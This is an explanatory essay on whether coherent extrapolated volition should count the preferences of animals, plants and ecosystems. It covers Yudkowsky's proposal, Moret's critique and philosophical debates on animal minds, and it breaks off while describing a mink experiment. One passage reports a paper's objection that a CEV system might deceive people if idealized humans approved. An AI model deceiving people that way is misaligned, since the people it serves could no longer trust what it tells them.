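# Whether the preferences of animals, plants and ecosystems belong in coherent extrapolated volition

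## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and whose wishes does it start from?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal people should give a superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and a founder of the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2004. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if humanity knew more, had thought for longer and had become more like the people it wishes to be. CEV starts from human wishes alone, so animals, plants and ecosystems have no say of their own, even though the AI would reshape the planet they share with us. The AI would take them into account only as far as humans, on reflection, would care about them. Whether that is right depends on ethics, on what animal minds are like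 and on how the procedure works.

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the designers give the AI a method for finding out what it should do, rather than specifying the answer themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, objected to giving the AI a list of good principles because any such list would leave out most of what people care about, and its programmers could not undo the mistake if they had got one of the principles wrong. He later gave the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to bring about as many glorious deaths in battle as it could. Doing whatever people ask for at the moment is hardly safer, since people are often confused, ignorant or self-destructive, which is how *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the worry behind CEV.

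### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A.

The 2004 essay describes what went wrong in four ways: Fred was disappointed and would have been happier with B; he will look back and wish he had chosen B; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and A was only his guess at it; and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. These amount to much the same thing for Fred, but they may not for other creatures. An animal can be disappointed by an empty box without being able to look back and wish it had chosen differently.

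Getting from Fred's decision to his volition requires a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. It takes in a model of Fred's mind (perhaps a complete readout of his brain) and whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond. It then estimates what Fred would want if he were upgraded, for example by gaining the missing knowledge, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky does not claim to know how to build this, and describes the middle step as "something complicated". He warns that calling a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" does not guarantee that it extrapolates volition, since one could give that name to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

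### The definition, clause by clause

The 2004 definition, half-jokingly called poetic, is one long sentence with eight clauses. Four of them describe improvements to the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates.

The diamond example illustrates "knew more": if Fred learned that his belief about the boxes was false, he would ask for box B. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see, and prefer, a simpler way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

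The clause "were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that a person has but disowns. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that this reason rationalizes his hatred of Steve, and that he sincerely believes hatred is never a reason to kill. Fred would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

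"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should work out what people would become together, rather than alone. People change by arguing and living with one another, and some of what makes them kinder comes from doing so. A man with a grudge against neighbors he has never met might drop it after some years in their company, and under this clause his volition includes that change.

The remaining clauses concern what the AI does with the results. "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" means that the AI should leave matters open when people could go either way. If nobody could predict whether humanity would choose to live in a few vast cities or in scattered villages, the AI should wait for the decision. "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" means that it should act only on matters where different people's wishes support one another. It can act on the wish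 not to starve, which nearly everyone would share, but not on preferences about pizza toppings, which differ from person to person.

"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people choose which parts of themselves should count. A smoker may want a cigarette but not want the craving to affect his future, so the procedure decides whether to count the craving before working out what his volition is. Last, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. If people on reflection would rather live under a constitution than under any kind of AI, the constitution should replace the AI.

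### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

Yudkowsky offers three measures of how an extrapolation can go badly even when nobody has made a mistake. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on things nobody can know or compute, that person's volition about the banana is spread out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse the banana if offered it and complain indignantly if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, he would agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer looked obvious. At long distance, he would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible", which is worse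 than finding it outrageous, because he would have to understand it to be outraged.

These measures help determine *coherence*, which is strong agreement, not cancelled by strong disagreement, among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point at issue. Coherence depends on how many people share a preference, how much they care and how settled their reasons are, so it is not a majority vote. A slight, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference in 10%.

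Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect humanity to agree on anything important. He argues that many quarrels rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, which the extrapolation removes, and that hatreds tend to cancel out. If two peoples hate each other, their wishes pull in opposite directions, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. This is an analogy and a hope, with no evidence behind it. Yudkowsky grants that the procedure might find nothing that humanity can be said to want, in which case it should fail visibly rather than force an answer. *Positive Alignment* declines to assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint.

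Under the essay's proposal, the AI also needs much broader agreement and a much more confident prediction to steer humanity into a narrow future than to keep humanity out of one. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that no present human could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

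This rule may not be a secure basis for defending animals' interests, even though "stop hurting them" is a "no". Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had decided that his rules about coherence and influence described a pleasant world to live in but might not belong in the initial procedure. He reasoned that a system that requires wide agreement before anything changes will also require it before anyone can change that requirement. He left both the rules and his second thoughts in the published text.

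### A beginning, and a late one

CEV is meant as an *initial dynamic*, a procedure that runs first and may then write its own successor. Its purpose, in Yudkowsky's words, is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The successor might be another AI, a legislature, or something no one has thought of. It might also admit new members, and the essay mentions chimpanzees as candidates for citizenship in a later round. CEV could therefore start from the wishes of humans alone and include other beings later, although only humans would decide whether to admit them.

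Yudkowsky also advises against trying CEV first. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong that he and others last updated in 2023, he recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on a complicated goal. He gives three reasons for caution. A CEV system would carry out an open-ended mission on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. Its goal refers back to itself. And phrases such as "know more" look simple but depend on value judgments, so the AI would first have to learn what people mean by them. He thinks a project's first advanced AI should do a limited task, and that CEV might be what everyone agrees to attempt afterwards. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he calls CEV unworkable on a first try. In a note added to the LessWrong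 entry in 2023, he also doubts that humans of present-day intelligence should implement CEV even after long deliberation.

CEV survives mainly as a standard for what a superintelligence ought to do if its makers could get it to do anything they chose, so the dispute over animals is not about a machine that anyone is about to switch on. Not everyone accepts CEV even as a standard. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should be aligned to, objects that CEV makes human wanting the only test of correctness, so a CEV system would deceive people if idealized humans approved of some benevolent deception. The paper instead proposes minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no volition could override. The objection also applies to animals, though the paper does not draw the connection. CEV guarantees hens no minimum protection, so what happens to them depends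 entirely on whose volitions are included and what those volitions contain.

### Who is in the base

The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. In the standard proposal, it consists of all living humans. The 2004 essay refers to "humanity's billions as they exist today", and the later entry specifies that this includes young children and uncontacted tribes. The base excludes the dead, people not yet born, and all nonhuman animals, plants and other organisms.

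The AI cannot work out whose wishes to start from by consulting wishes, because somebody must first tell it whose to consult. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret makes this point using Seth Baum's distinction between three decisions that designers have to make: *standing* (whose views or interests count), *measurement* (how to identify them) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). Yudkowsky gives standing to living humans, chiefly for the sake of fairness among the people who would have to live with the result. Moret thinks this is the wrong choice and wants to include every sentient being from the start.

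A being can affect the outcome in two ways. Under *direct inclusion*, it is in the base and its own volition counts. Under *indirect inclusion*, it is outside the base and counts only as far as those inside care about it. Suppose a hen lives in a wire cage too small for her to open her wings. If she is included indirectly, the AI computes no volition for her, though the extrapolated humans would know the full extent of her distress. If they would then want her out of the cage, firmly and without much opposition, she gets out. If they would be indifferent, she stays, however much she suffers. If she is included directly, the AI estimates what she herself would want, starting from her own brain, and pools that estimate with everyone else's. She would then have some influence on the outcome even if no human thought about her.

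The difference disappears if humans, on reflection, would give the hen's suffering the weight it deserves, and it grows the further they would fall short. Defenders of the standard proposal can therefore believe that hens matter. They and their critics disagree mostly about how far to trust the humans whose wishes the process starts from.

Three more terms recur in that argument. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An *interest* is something that makes a being's life go better or worse, whether or not the being wants it. For example, a hen has an interest in being vaccinated against a disease she knows nothing about, though she may well struggle against the needle. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, not merely because someone else is fond of it or finds it useful. Philosophers disagree about whether a being must be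 sentient to be a moral patient. What animals want differs from what is in their interest more often than it does for adult humans, so it is awkward that Moret sometimes speaks of including animals' volitions and sometimes of including their interests. A system that followed the hen's wishes might not vaccinate her, even though the vaccine would be good for her.

Whether other organisms belong in the base comes down to three questions.

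1. Do they have preferences? If a tree wants nothing, it has no volition to put into the base, though humans may still care what becomes of it.
2. Can anyone extrapolate those preferences? Fred can learn where the diamond is and remain Fred. It is much less clear what it would mean for a hen to know more and think faster, or whether what came out at the end would still be a hen's wish.
3. Should they count directly, or is it enough that the humans in the base would care?

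## Why would only humans be included?

People often ask why CEV's extrapolation base should include only humans. In the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky gives three replies to the question "Why not include mammals?"

1. Including mammals might be a mistake, and the designers would have built it into the procedure. If mammals ought to have a say, extrapolated humans will realize this and give them one.
2. Someone who cares about how animals fare might still regret giving power to their extrapolated wishes, which could be very strange.
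3. People disagree about animals. It is fairer to let those who care about them spend part of their own influence on protecting them than to build one side's view into the AI.

### Could humans let the animals in later?

The first reply depends on the procedure being able to admit new members later. Yudkowsky's 2004 example was citizenship for chimpanzees, which he used to explain why the AI should not simply grant each individual's wishes separately. A designer who tried this would first have to define an individual, and could not correct the definition afterwards. Under CEV, a majority of extrapolated volitions could change it. He did not assume that a majority would reject the chimpanzees. In the same essay, he lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people may one day recognize as crimes, along with sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools.

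Yudkowsky argues that the designers gain nothing by including animals at the start. If animals ought to have a say, almost all of us would come to think so after considering the matter for long enough, and our extrapolated volitions would give them one. If our extrapolated volitions would refuse, he concludes, then giving animals a say is not right, and the designers have no good reason to insist on it.

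This argument is conclusive only if "right" means whatever our extrapolated volitions would decide. If a hen's suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, a refusal to include hens might only show that even improved humans care too little about them. Yudkowsky's view of "right" is roughly the kind the argument requires. He thinks that what a person means by "right" is what that person would want given all the facts, all the arguments and perfect self-knowledge. But his definition refers to one person's extrapolated volition, whereas CEV pools billions of them. A woman might still want hens to have a say after hearing every argument, while most of humanity remained indifferent. On Yudkowsky's account, she would be correct that leaving the hens out is wrong, but the AI would still leave them out.

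Elsewhere, Yudkowsky does not treat humanity's verdict as final. In 2004, he wrote that a CEV has "no moral authority", and he considered what would happen if four-fifths of humanity turned out to be selfish at heart. They might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. In the LessWrong entry, he imagines that 90% of people would be content to own artificial people and hurt them, and he asks what fairness to the artificial people would require. He suggests giving the project's contributors a veto, and does not claim that humanity's approval would make the treatment right. Like the hen, the artificial people are affected by the outcome but have no say in it, so if extrapolated humanity can be wrong about them, it can also be wrong about her.

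The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks human preferences may be enough. According to Moret, Russell suggests in his book *Human Compatible* that people's preferences already include the well-being of animals, so an AI that served those preferences with more foresight than people usually show might protect animals well enough. Russell also finds it hard to justify an AI that cares about animals directly, because it would care about them more than humans do, but this objection assumes that humans already care about animals as much as they should.

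### Which mistake is easier to undo?

In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted the initial procedure to avoid irreversible steps. An AI that served humanity jointly could later decide to serve each person separately, but he called that move a "one-way hatch" because people would then have no way to change the arrangement together. He also thought that extra rules are harder to remove from the structure than to add. By the same reasoning, it looks safer to start with too few members than with too many.

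Suppose the designers include chickens, and chickens turn out not to matter morally. Humans could then remove them only if the pooled volitions favored it, and the pool would contain billions of chickens. If the designers instead leave chickens out and chickens do matter, humans would soon admit them if they recognized the mistake on reflection, but in that case they would have looked after the chickens anyway. If humans would not recognize the mistake, nothing in the procedure would ever correct it, because the chickens would have no influence.

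Wrongful inclusion might not be permanent either. Yudkowsky feared that a selfish majority would rewrite the procedure to leave out everyone else, so he accepted that members can lose their places. Humans could easily remove the chickens if the designers had given the chickens a small share of influence, but might never manage it if chickens outweighed humans. Admitting animals later could also be harder than the chimpanzee example suggests. If the AI acts only on strong agreement without strong opposition, a determined minority of humans could keep chimpanzees out even if most people would welcome them.

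Moret thinks that uncertainty about animals favors including them. He argues that a non-negligible chance that a being is sentient is enough, because some chance of harming it is worse than none, all else equal. But all else is not equal here, because giving influence to a being that feels nothing takes influence away from beings that feel. His argument also more directly supports taking a being's possible suffering into account than pooling its wishes with everyone else's. Still, he is right that doubt alone about whether animals matter doesn't justify leaving them out, since the designers could be wrong in either direction.

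### An argument that would exclude most people

Yudkowsky points out a serious problem with his own argument, which is that the people who contribute to a CEV project could use it to exclude everyone else. They could say that extrapolating the rest of humanity might be a mistake, and that if it is not, their own extrapolated volitions will include everyone else later. They could also say that they care about other people's welfare but do not want to be bound by other people's extrapolated wishes, which might contain "some spectacular horror". He accepts that the worries about mistakes and strange wishes, taken alone, would support a contributors-only CEV just as well as a human-only one. Yet he designed CEV partly to stop a project's members from taking the future for themselves.

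His example of a horror in the animal case is a world in which extrapolated animals outvote the humans, become God-Emperors and rule over other animals that suffer. Nobody can say how likely this is. Ignorance about what someone would want cannot be enough to exclude them, or the contributors would have to exclude most of humanity. The degree of ignorance might still matter, because the contributors know much more about how a stranger in another country would think, given time and better information, than about how a squirrel would. Moret also concludes that if it is important to keep animals out because they would change the result, then the choice of base affects how the AI will treat them, and nobody can claim that animals would receive the same consideration whether or not they are included.

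Moret supports the point with two hypothetical cases. In one, the AI extrapolates only the volition of the chief executive of the laboratory that builds it. In the other, it extrapolates only the volition of men, and women count only as far as men on reflection would care about them. Moret says we should reject this second plan if we could include everyone, because although men might give women's interests the same weight as their own after enough thought, there is a real chance that they would not, and women would then suffer. Including only humans exposes animals to the same kind of risk, and he thinks the risk to them is greater because humans tend to care less about other species than about one another.

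Anyone who rejects a men-only CEV purely because of what might happen to women will find it hard to accept a human-only one. But there are other grounds for rejecting a men-only CEV. Women can refuse to fund the project or work on it, vote against it and fight it, and men have no right to expect anything else, whereas chickens can do none of this. If that difference justifies treating the two cases differently, as Yudkowsky's argument about fairness requires, the analogy between them is weaker than it looks.

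### What living humans could agree on

Yudkowsky calls living humans the *Schelling point* for deciding who gets an extrapolated vote. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people are likely to settle on because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock.

Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and Bob wants it to follow his. To win Carol's support, Alice would have to convince her that Alice's volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with Carol's. Carol would do better to ask the AI to extrapolate her volition too, and everyone else would do better to ask the same for themselves. They would all end up agreeing on CEV, although they may disagree about almost everything they will use it to decide. Yudkowsky compares them to two physicists who disagree about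 the mass of the electron but agree that experiments are a good way to find out.

The group includes everyone who takes part in politics now and could support a project or turn against it, which excludes the dead. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolated humans may decide to include the physicist Leo Szilard, but if they do not, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Other mammals are excluded for the same reason. They do not sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry at people who try to take over the world.

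This is also why Yudkowsky thinks that people who care about animals should use their own influence to protect them. Suppose Alice wants hens protected and Bob does not care. If the designers put hens in the base, Alice gets what she wants from the start and keeps all her influence for other purposes. Bob may think this unfair, and Yudkowsky says the designers have no particular reason to listen to Alice rather than Bob. Under a human-only CEV, Alice would have to use some of her influence on behalf of the hens. He expects that even a small group with strong feelings could protect them this way.

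That rule treats Alice and Bob even-handedly, but it makes the hen's safety one of the things Alice wants for herself. If she asked the AI to count her neighbor's baby, nobody would make her give up anything in return, because the baby has a claim of her own. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the hen has such a claim, so a rule that treats the hen as one of Alice's preferences assumes that Bob is right.

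However, a test of fairness that Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 implies, when applied to other species, that humans should not be the only ones included. He imagined members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, and they could not get him to include only Muslims, so they would tell him to extrapolate the volition of everyone in the world. They should then take their own advice. Similarly, if another species were about to build the machine, humans would hardly advise it to extrapolate only its own members and hope that they turn out to be kind to the rest of us, so humans should not do this either.

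The test concerns which rule people would want a builder they distrust to follow, while the Schelling argument concerns whose cooperation the builder needs. Both favor including all living humans, but they give different results for animals, who have a stake in what the builder does but no cooperation to withhold.

Moret appeals to the principle of *all-affected interests* from democratic theory, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to be represented in making it. He uses it to answer the objection that including animals would be undemocratic because most people would vote against it. He replies that this objection assumes only humans have a claim to representation, although a superintelligence could affect every sentient being. The principle is controversial even when applied only to humans, since it seems to give foreigners a vote on any policy that affects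 them. It also leaves open what form representation should take. Parents and courts represent a baby without asking her what she wants, and someone could represent animals in a similar way. So the principle supports giving animals some kind of standing, but not necessarily a place in the extrapolation base.

### Infants and uncontacted tribes

The base includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who are as powerless as animals. Yudkowsky would also include any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) whom future medicine could bring back, though they are just as powerless. He gives four reasons for including these groups. Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems more like being a "jerk" than ignoring the wishes of the dead. They will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offense if they were left out, and including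 them keeps the boundary simple.

The first two reasons also apply to animals. Hens are alive and powerless, and many animals will be present in the future unless the AI decides otherwise. Moret thinks ignoring them is just as unfair as ignoring powerless humans. He adds that people's sense of whom it is rude to ignore has changed over time. Designers in an earlier age who chose the base by what felt acceptable would have left out many of the powerless humans whom designers would include today.

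The argument that excluding someone would offend their relatives is weaker for animals, although many people would be offended if dogs were excluded. But it also gives little reason to include an uncontacted tribe, whose members' relatives have probably not heard of AI either.

The simple boundary excludes animals, but a reader who argued with Moret online gave a good explanation of why having a simple boundary might matter. If the people backing CEV left out the Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and refuse contact with outsiders, the Sentinelese could do nothing about it. But other people with little power would then have reason to fear that someone might redraw the line to exclude them too. Including the Sentinelese removes that fear, and the others give up little by doing so, since the Sentinelese are human and unlikely to have wildly different values. "All sentient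 beings" is a much vaguer group, and humans might have to give up a great deal to include it.

Moret answers that simplicity does not make a proposal morally better, since extrapolating a single person would be simpler still. This is true, but the boundary is supposed to hold an alliance together, and few people would join an alliance to serve one person. A better answer is that "mammals", the group in the original question, is about as clear as "humans", since zoologists can easily tell a mammal from a bird. However, the human members would lose influence if they admitted other mammals, and other mammals could not retaliate if they refused.

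Animals are excluded because their wishes might be strange and because they cannot bargain. Both reasons also apply to infants, whom Yudkowsky includes. In 2004, he suggested that a baby extrapolated entirely on her own might turn into something very unlike a human adult, because the mind of a six-month-old contains no plan to grow up. His reasons for including powerless humans do not justify excluding animals, unless one adds that the species boundary is the only one on which people would agree.

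That might be true, in which case the Schelling argument is good practical advice even if it is poor ethics. Builders who insisted on including animals might lose the support of people who would otherwise accept CEV. Moret concedes that where some of the decision-makers strongly prefer a human-only base, trying to include all sentient beings could provoke a backlash and leave animals worse off. He claims only that there are very strong reasons for including them, and allows that other reasons could outweigh these.

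### Does the case for animals need a standard beyond human values?

Some readers doubt that Moret has a standard for calling a human-only CEV inadequate. One asked him where the belief that animal suffering is bad comes from. If it is an ordinary human value, CEV will take it into account. If it follows from logic, extrapolated humans will work it out. If only a few people hold it, the rest of humanity has no obligation to go along with them. And if it is supposed to be true regardless of what anyone values, the critic could not see how it differed from a religious belief. Another reader called the argument circular, because animals' pain is a reason to include them only if they already matter.

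He replied that he was writing for people who already accept that animals matter and that their suffering is bad, as he says contemporary moral philosophers generally do. He wants to persuade the many among them who still think a human-only base is good enough. He takes no position on whether moral claims are true independently of what people value, and he thinks practical ethics can make progress without settling this, much as physicists can learn about the world without a complete theory of knowledge. He also objected to the critic's suggestion that humans have a practical reason to include one another but not animals. If people had to include only those whose cooperation they needed, laboratory staff who could build a superintelligence without anyone's help would have to include only themselves.

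This answers the charge of circularity, since someone can believe that animals matter and still trust extrapolated humans to look after them. The question of where the standard comes from is harder. But the critic's answers assume that humanity has a set of values before anyone has decided whose values to count or how to combine them. Baum (2020) disagrees, arguing that society has no single aggregate ethical view because the result depends on the designers' decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. He concludes that designers who defer to the views of society have only a weak ethical basis for doing so. Different bases might even give different answers about whom to include. For example, a CEV based only on men might well approve of including only men.

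The critic also asked why anyone should program an AI to do something other than follow human values. But people who care about hens are human, and they act on their own values when they press for hens to be included. They still have to give everyone else a reason to agree. The same critic described how humans who are about to be left out could do this. If a mob is building an AI that will serve only the mob, outsiders can do nothing once it is running, so they need to find allies beforehand and make their inclusion a condition of cooperating. People who care about hens can make the same demand on the hens' behalf before the AI starts.

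## What counts as a preference, and do animals have preferences?

An AI can extrapolate a hen's wishes only if she has some. Ordinary speech is little help in deciding whether she does, since people say both that a dog wants his dinner and that a plant wants more light. The word "preference" covers at least five things, some of which require a more complex mind than others. A hen who lives near a tray of loose earth in which she could bathe can illustrate them.

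1. *A tendency to move towards a state.* She drifts towards the tray. A thermostat has a tendency in this sense, since it keeps bringing the room back to 20 degrees.
2. *A consistent pattern of choice.* Whenever she can go either to the earth or to bare wire, she goes to the earth.
3. *A felt liking or aversion.* Bathing feels good to her, or going without it feels bad.
4. *A desire guided by beliefs.* She wants to bathe, believes that the tray is behind the left-hand door, and pushes that door for this reason. If she learned that the tray was behind the other door, she would push that one.
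5. *A desire that she can assess and endorse.* She can ask herself whether she would be better off without her fondness for earth, and decide to keep it.

The list runs roughly from weakest to strongest, but a being can have one item on it without having all the weaker ones. An animal too ill to move may feel pain but make no choices, and a chess program arguably uses information about the board to pick its moves without feeling anything.

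### What does CEV need to start with?

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for the wrong box because he is mistaken about which one holds what he wants, so the AI can correct his belief and still act on his desire. A bare tendency, such as a thermostat's, involves no belief for the AI to correct. If someone holds a match to the thermostat and the room goes cold, the people in the room may mind, but the thermostat has no desire that could be frustrated.

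A pattern of choice is not enough to count as a preference either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a creature has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it has them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives the objection that thermostats and laptops would then have them too. An AI that counted every predictable pattern as a preference would have to extrapolate the preferences of these devices as well.

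Feelings are a better candidate for what counts as a preference. Moret argues that all sentient beings, because they are sentient, have desires at least in the broad sense that they want good experiences and want to be free of bad ones. These desires give an AI little to extrapolate from, since if a creature felt only a wish for less of some experience, the AI would have to work out everything else. But they do give the AI something to serve, and the creature would be worse off if the AI got it wrong.

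CEV requires the ability to endorse a desire only for the extrapolation itself, not for inclusion in the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky lists greater self-knowledge, and to some degree greater self-control, among the improvements the AI makes to its model of a person, so a person doesn't need to have them already. A six-month-old baby is in the base even though she cannot assess her desires. A hen's inability to assess hers may make it hard for the AI to work out what she would want on reflection, but it cannot be the reason to exclude her from the base.

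### Frey and the rare-book collector

The philosopher R. G. Frey thought that animals have no desires. Persson (1983) divides his argument into two claims: desires require beliefs, and beliefs require language. Frey's example is a collector of rare books who wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. According to Frey, the collector believes that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A cat doesn't understand sentences, so it cannot believe that one is true. It therefore has no beliefs, and so no desires.

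Frey accepted that animals suffer, and he complained that critics had misread him about this. In a passage from *Interests and Rights*, which *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008) reproduces, he says that animals are conscious and can suffer, but lack the reflective awareness that lets people see their experiences and acts as their own. He therefore grants them feelings but nothing further up the list. This oddly implies that a hen with a broken leg is in pain but does not want the pain to stop. He could say that she only recoils from it, but if the pain feels bad to her and she tries to get away from it for that reason, it is hard to see what she lacks except the words.

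Both of his claims are doubtful. The collector's desire depends on a belief about what he owns, but a thirsty animal does not seem to need to believe that it lacks water before it can want a drink. The claim about language leads to a regress. If every belief is a belief that some sentence is true, then believing that the sentence is true means believing that a second sentence, about the first, is true, and so on without end. It is also hard to see how a child could learn what "ball" means if she had no beliefs about balls, or about the person pointing at one, until she could talk.

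### Davidson and surprise

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up a tree. We say he thinks the cat is up there, but he might think of it as a cat or as a small furry object, and of the tree as a tree or as the tallest thing in the yard. Such differences matter to what a person believes. Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Davidson thought that we could not tell from the behavior of an animal without speech which description is right. He also thought that a dog could not have a belief about a cat without having many other beliefs, such as that cats are animals and that they can move around freely, and that we have no good grounds for thinking the dog has these.

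David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, replied that when we say the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, we mean only to identify the situation his belief is about, and leave open how he thinks of it. Others expect that experiments on what animals can tell apart will help narrow down how they think of things. The second argument proves too much, because two people can both believe that the cat is up the tree even though no two people share all their background beliefs about cats. An AI that could read the dog's brain in detail would also have much more evidence of what he believes than his barking.

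Davidson's main argument concerns surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you are surprised. Davidson thought this surprise involves realizing that your earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of a belief. He thought a creature can get this concept only by comparing its view of the world with someone else's, and that this takes language. He concluded that animals, lacking language, have no concept of belief and therefore no beliefs.

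According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers thinks surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a clash between "there is a coin" and "there is no coin", and responds by widening the eyes and raising alertness. The mechanism has to keep track of the coin, but not of anyone's beliefs about it.

In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), the philosopher Adina Roskies tests Davidson's argument against research on children. Most developmental psychologists think children do not understand that other people can have false beliefs until they are about four. Yet a two-year-old who says "I want the green monkey" plainly wants it, so a child can have desires and beliefs without the concept of a belief, and one of Davidson's two steps fails. Some psychologists disagree and think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the concept of a belief does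 not depend on language, and the other step fails instead.

Davidson may have meant something less demanding, that having the concept of a belief is understanding that the world can differ from how one thinks it is. Surprise would then be a sign of this understanding. Roskies answers with an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. They had evidently expected two, although they could not speak.

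The experiment is weaker evidence against Davidson than the two-year-old is. A longer look shows that the infant expected something else, but not necessarily that she noticed she had been wrong, which is what Davidson meant by surprise. Roskies also mentions unpublished work in which the psychologist Susan Carey questions how researchers have interpreted some studies of this kind. But the two-year-old can already talk, so her case refutes Davidson's argument without proving that creatures with no language have beliefs. Even so, defenders of a human-only CEV cannot easily use his argument, because it implies that babies, like hens, have no wishes, and these defenders want babies included in the base.

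### Regan and Singer

The best-known defenders of animals disagree about what a preference requires. Tom Regan, an American philosopher who argued that many animals have rights, held that they have *preference autonomy*, meaning that they have preferences and can act to satisfy them. This standard is lower than the one Immanuel Kant set. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, Kant thought that desires can move both animals and people to act, but that only people can stand back from their desires and choose what to do. For Regan, a dog who goes to the door because he wants to go out has preference autonomy even if he never wonders whether he ought to want this. Regan therefore claims that animals have desires guided by beliefs, but not that they can endorse those desires, and he makes the claim chiefly for adult mammals.

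Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, has a less demanding standard for moral worth than Regan. According to *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005), Singer bases judgments of moral worth on sentience and the capacity to satisfy preferences, while Regan appeals to capacities such as cognition, self-awareness and self-determination. On Singer's view, a pig's preference not to be in pain counts as much as a person's similar preference. Persson points out that people and animals may still receive very different treatment, because their different mental abilities give them different interests. For example, a pig loses nothing if nobody teaches her to read.

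Singer's use of animal preferences does not lead directly to including animals in CEV's base. He adds up the preferences a pig actually has, whereas CEV would use the preferences it would have if it were greatly improved. Someone could agree with him that the pig's preferences matter as much as anyone's and still think the AI should take them as they are.

*Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* also warns that focusing on capacities like these encourages self-serving prejudice. The same complaint applies to the five senses of preference, since humans are best at the one at the top of the list. That would be a good reason not to treat the top as worth more than the bottom. But the five senses still differ, and an AI that had to extrapolate a hen's wishes would have to deal with those differences.

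### What will a mink pay for a swim?

The simplest way to find out what an animal prefers is to offer it two things and see which it chooses. A hen who spends her day on litter when she could stand on wire prefers litter to wire. But her choice does not show how much she cares. Someone who always takes tea over coffee may hardly mind getting coffee. Researchers therefore test how hard an animal will work for what it wants. They make hens squeeze through narrow gaps or push heavy doors to reach a nest, and cows push a weighted gate to get to pasture.

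Fur farms keep mink in wire cages of about 90 by 40 by 30 centimeters, while a wild mink patrols a territory one to four kilometers long and dives for some of its prey. Opponents of fur farming say the cages frustrate the animals. Its defenders point out that farmed mink are healthy and breed well, which suggests they have adapted.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tried to measure the preferences of 16 mink, eight of each sex, by testing how much effort they would make to reach different resources. Each mink lived alone in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments of about the same size. One compartment had a pool of water 20 centimeters deep. Five others held a raised platform, a box of hay that could serve as a second nest, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and a changing supply of new objects such as traffic cones. The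 seventh was empty, to show whether the mink would work just for extra room. The researchers loaded the doors with weights from 0 to 1.25 kilograms, in steps of 0.25 kilograms, and kept each weight in place for a week.

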